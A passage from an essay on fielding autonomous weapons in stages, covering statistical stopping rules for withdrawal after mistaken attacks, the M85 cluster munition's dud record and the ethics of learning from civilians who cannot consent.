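A government that fields a weapon in stages needs a stopping rule, which fixes in advance how many mistakes will lead to withdrawal. Suppose it approves a weapon on the understanding that 1% of its attacks will be mistaken, and will withdraw it if there are four or more mistakes in the first 100 attacks. If the weapon's true error rate is p and its errors are independent, the chance of withdrawal is:

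1 − Σ C(100, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(100 − k), summed over k from 0 to 3

Here C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 100 attacks go wrong. The rule would withdraw a weapon that truly errs 1% of the time in only 2% of cases. But it would catch a weapon that errs three times as often in only 35% of cases. A stricter rule catches more bad weapons and also removes more good ones:

| Mistakes that trigger withdrawal | Withdrawn if the true rate is 1% | Withdrawn if the true rate is 3% |
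|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2% | 35% |
| 3 | 8% | 58% |
| 2 | 26% | 81% |
| 1 | 63% | 95% |

Withdrawing a good weapon can also lead to more deaths. If soldiers make mistakes in 2% of attacks, using them instead of a weapon with a 1% error rate means ten more mistaken attacks in the next 1,000, and so does keeping a weapon with a 3% error rate instead of using soldiers. A government that thought the two kinds of weapon equally likely would expect the least harm over those 1,000 attacks if it withdrew the weapon at its second mistake. If it were 80% sure that the weapon was good, it would do best to wait for the fourth, though withdrawing it at the third would be almost as good. A lenient rule therefore makes sense only when there is already strong evidence that the weapon is good.

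Observing a weapon over more attacks separates good weapons from bad ones more reliably. If the army withdrew a weapon at its seventh mistake in 300 attacks, it would remove a weapon that makes mistakes in 1% of attacks about 3% of the time, and one that makes mistakes in 3% of attacks about 80% of the time. However, the army would have to accept up to seven mistaken attacks before it acts, instead of up to four.

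These figures assume that the army finds every mistake. If it finds only half of them, the original rule will catch the 3% weapon only about 6% of the time. Investigations also take time. If investigators need a month to establish what a target was, and the weapon makes 50 attacks a week, it will have made about 200 more attacks before the army learns of the fourth mistake. To prevent this, the army would have to pause after each stage until the investigators had finished.

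The enemy's tactics will also change, so the army has to keep counting mistakes after the first 100 attacks. If it applies the rule separately to every 100 attacks, a weapon with a constant 1% error rate has about a 31% chance of triggering withdrawal at some point in its first 2,000. One remedy is to suspend and retest the weapon after the fourth mistake, rather than scrap it.

A rule like this would have stopped the M85 very quickly. At a 10% failure rate, the 98 bomblets in two shells have a 99% chance of leaving four or more duds. Britain fired 2,098 such shells in Iraq in 2003, but nobody recorded the duds systematically. *Out of Balance* (2011), by the campaign group Article 36, found that Britain could have gathered such information but didn't, and that officials dismissed other organisations' data as unproven.

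The promise of few duds may even have made British forces less careful about where they used the M85. King and colleagues cite a Human Rights Watch finding that it "lulled" them. Approval can change how people use a weapon, so a government should also watch whether crews start sending it to places they would previously have avoided.

### Evidence from people who did not consent

Staged fielding uses the people near a weapon's first targets as a source of evidence without asking them. Patients in a drug trial can usually say no or quit later, but a farmer living near the targets can't opt out of the weapon's first 100 attacks and may not know that they have begun.

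Defenders can reply that every new weapon and every new soldier has to be sent into the field for the first time. Armies don't ask villagers for permission before sending out a 19-year-old, and they learn how good he is partly by watching what he does. This seems right when an army would make an attack anyway and has good reason to believe that the new weapon endangers civilians no more than its soldiers would. Recording the result then doesn't add to anyone's risk.

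The reply doesn't justify making extra attacks, or choosing a more crowded place, in order to learn more. It also doesn't justify skipping safer ways to learn, such as first running the weapon with its gun disconnected. And an army might be tempted to start where victims are least likely to be heard, which would be unfair to them and would hide the mistakes the trial is supposed to count.

An army that justifies using a weapon early by what it will learn must also record how the weapon performs. People around Basra lived with unexploded M85 bomblets after 2003, but the few records kept there were too poor to establish a failure rate, so there was no figure from Basra to consult when Israel fired the same type of bomblet into Lebanon three years later.

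The choice between the three options should depend on how well the army can count mistakes and how much harm a mistake would do. A gun that shoots down drones over a closed base suits narrow approval. For a weapon that attacks vehicles on farmland, a government could allow a few copies, a fixed number of attacks and a pause for investigation, if earlier trials gave good reason to think the weapon at least as safe as the crews. For a weapon that picks out fighters in a town, refusal is the better choice until someone finds a way to count its mistakes. Investigators there often couldn't establish who the dead were, so the army would have almost no confirmed mistakes on which to base a decision to stop.
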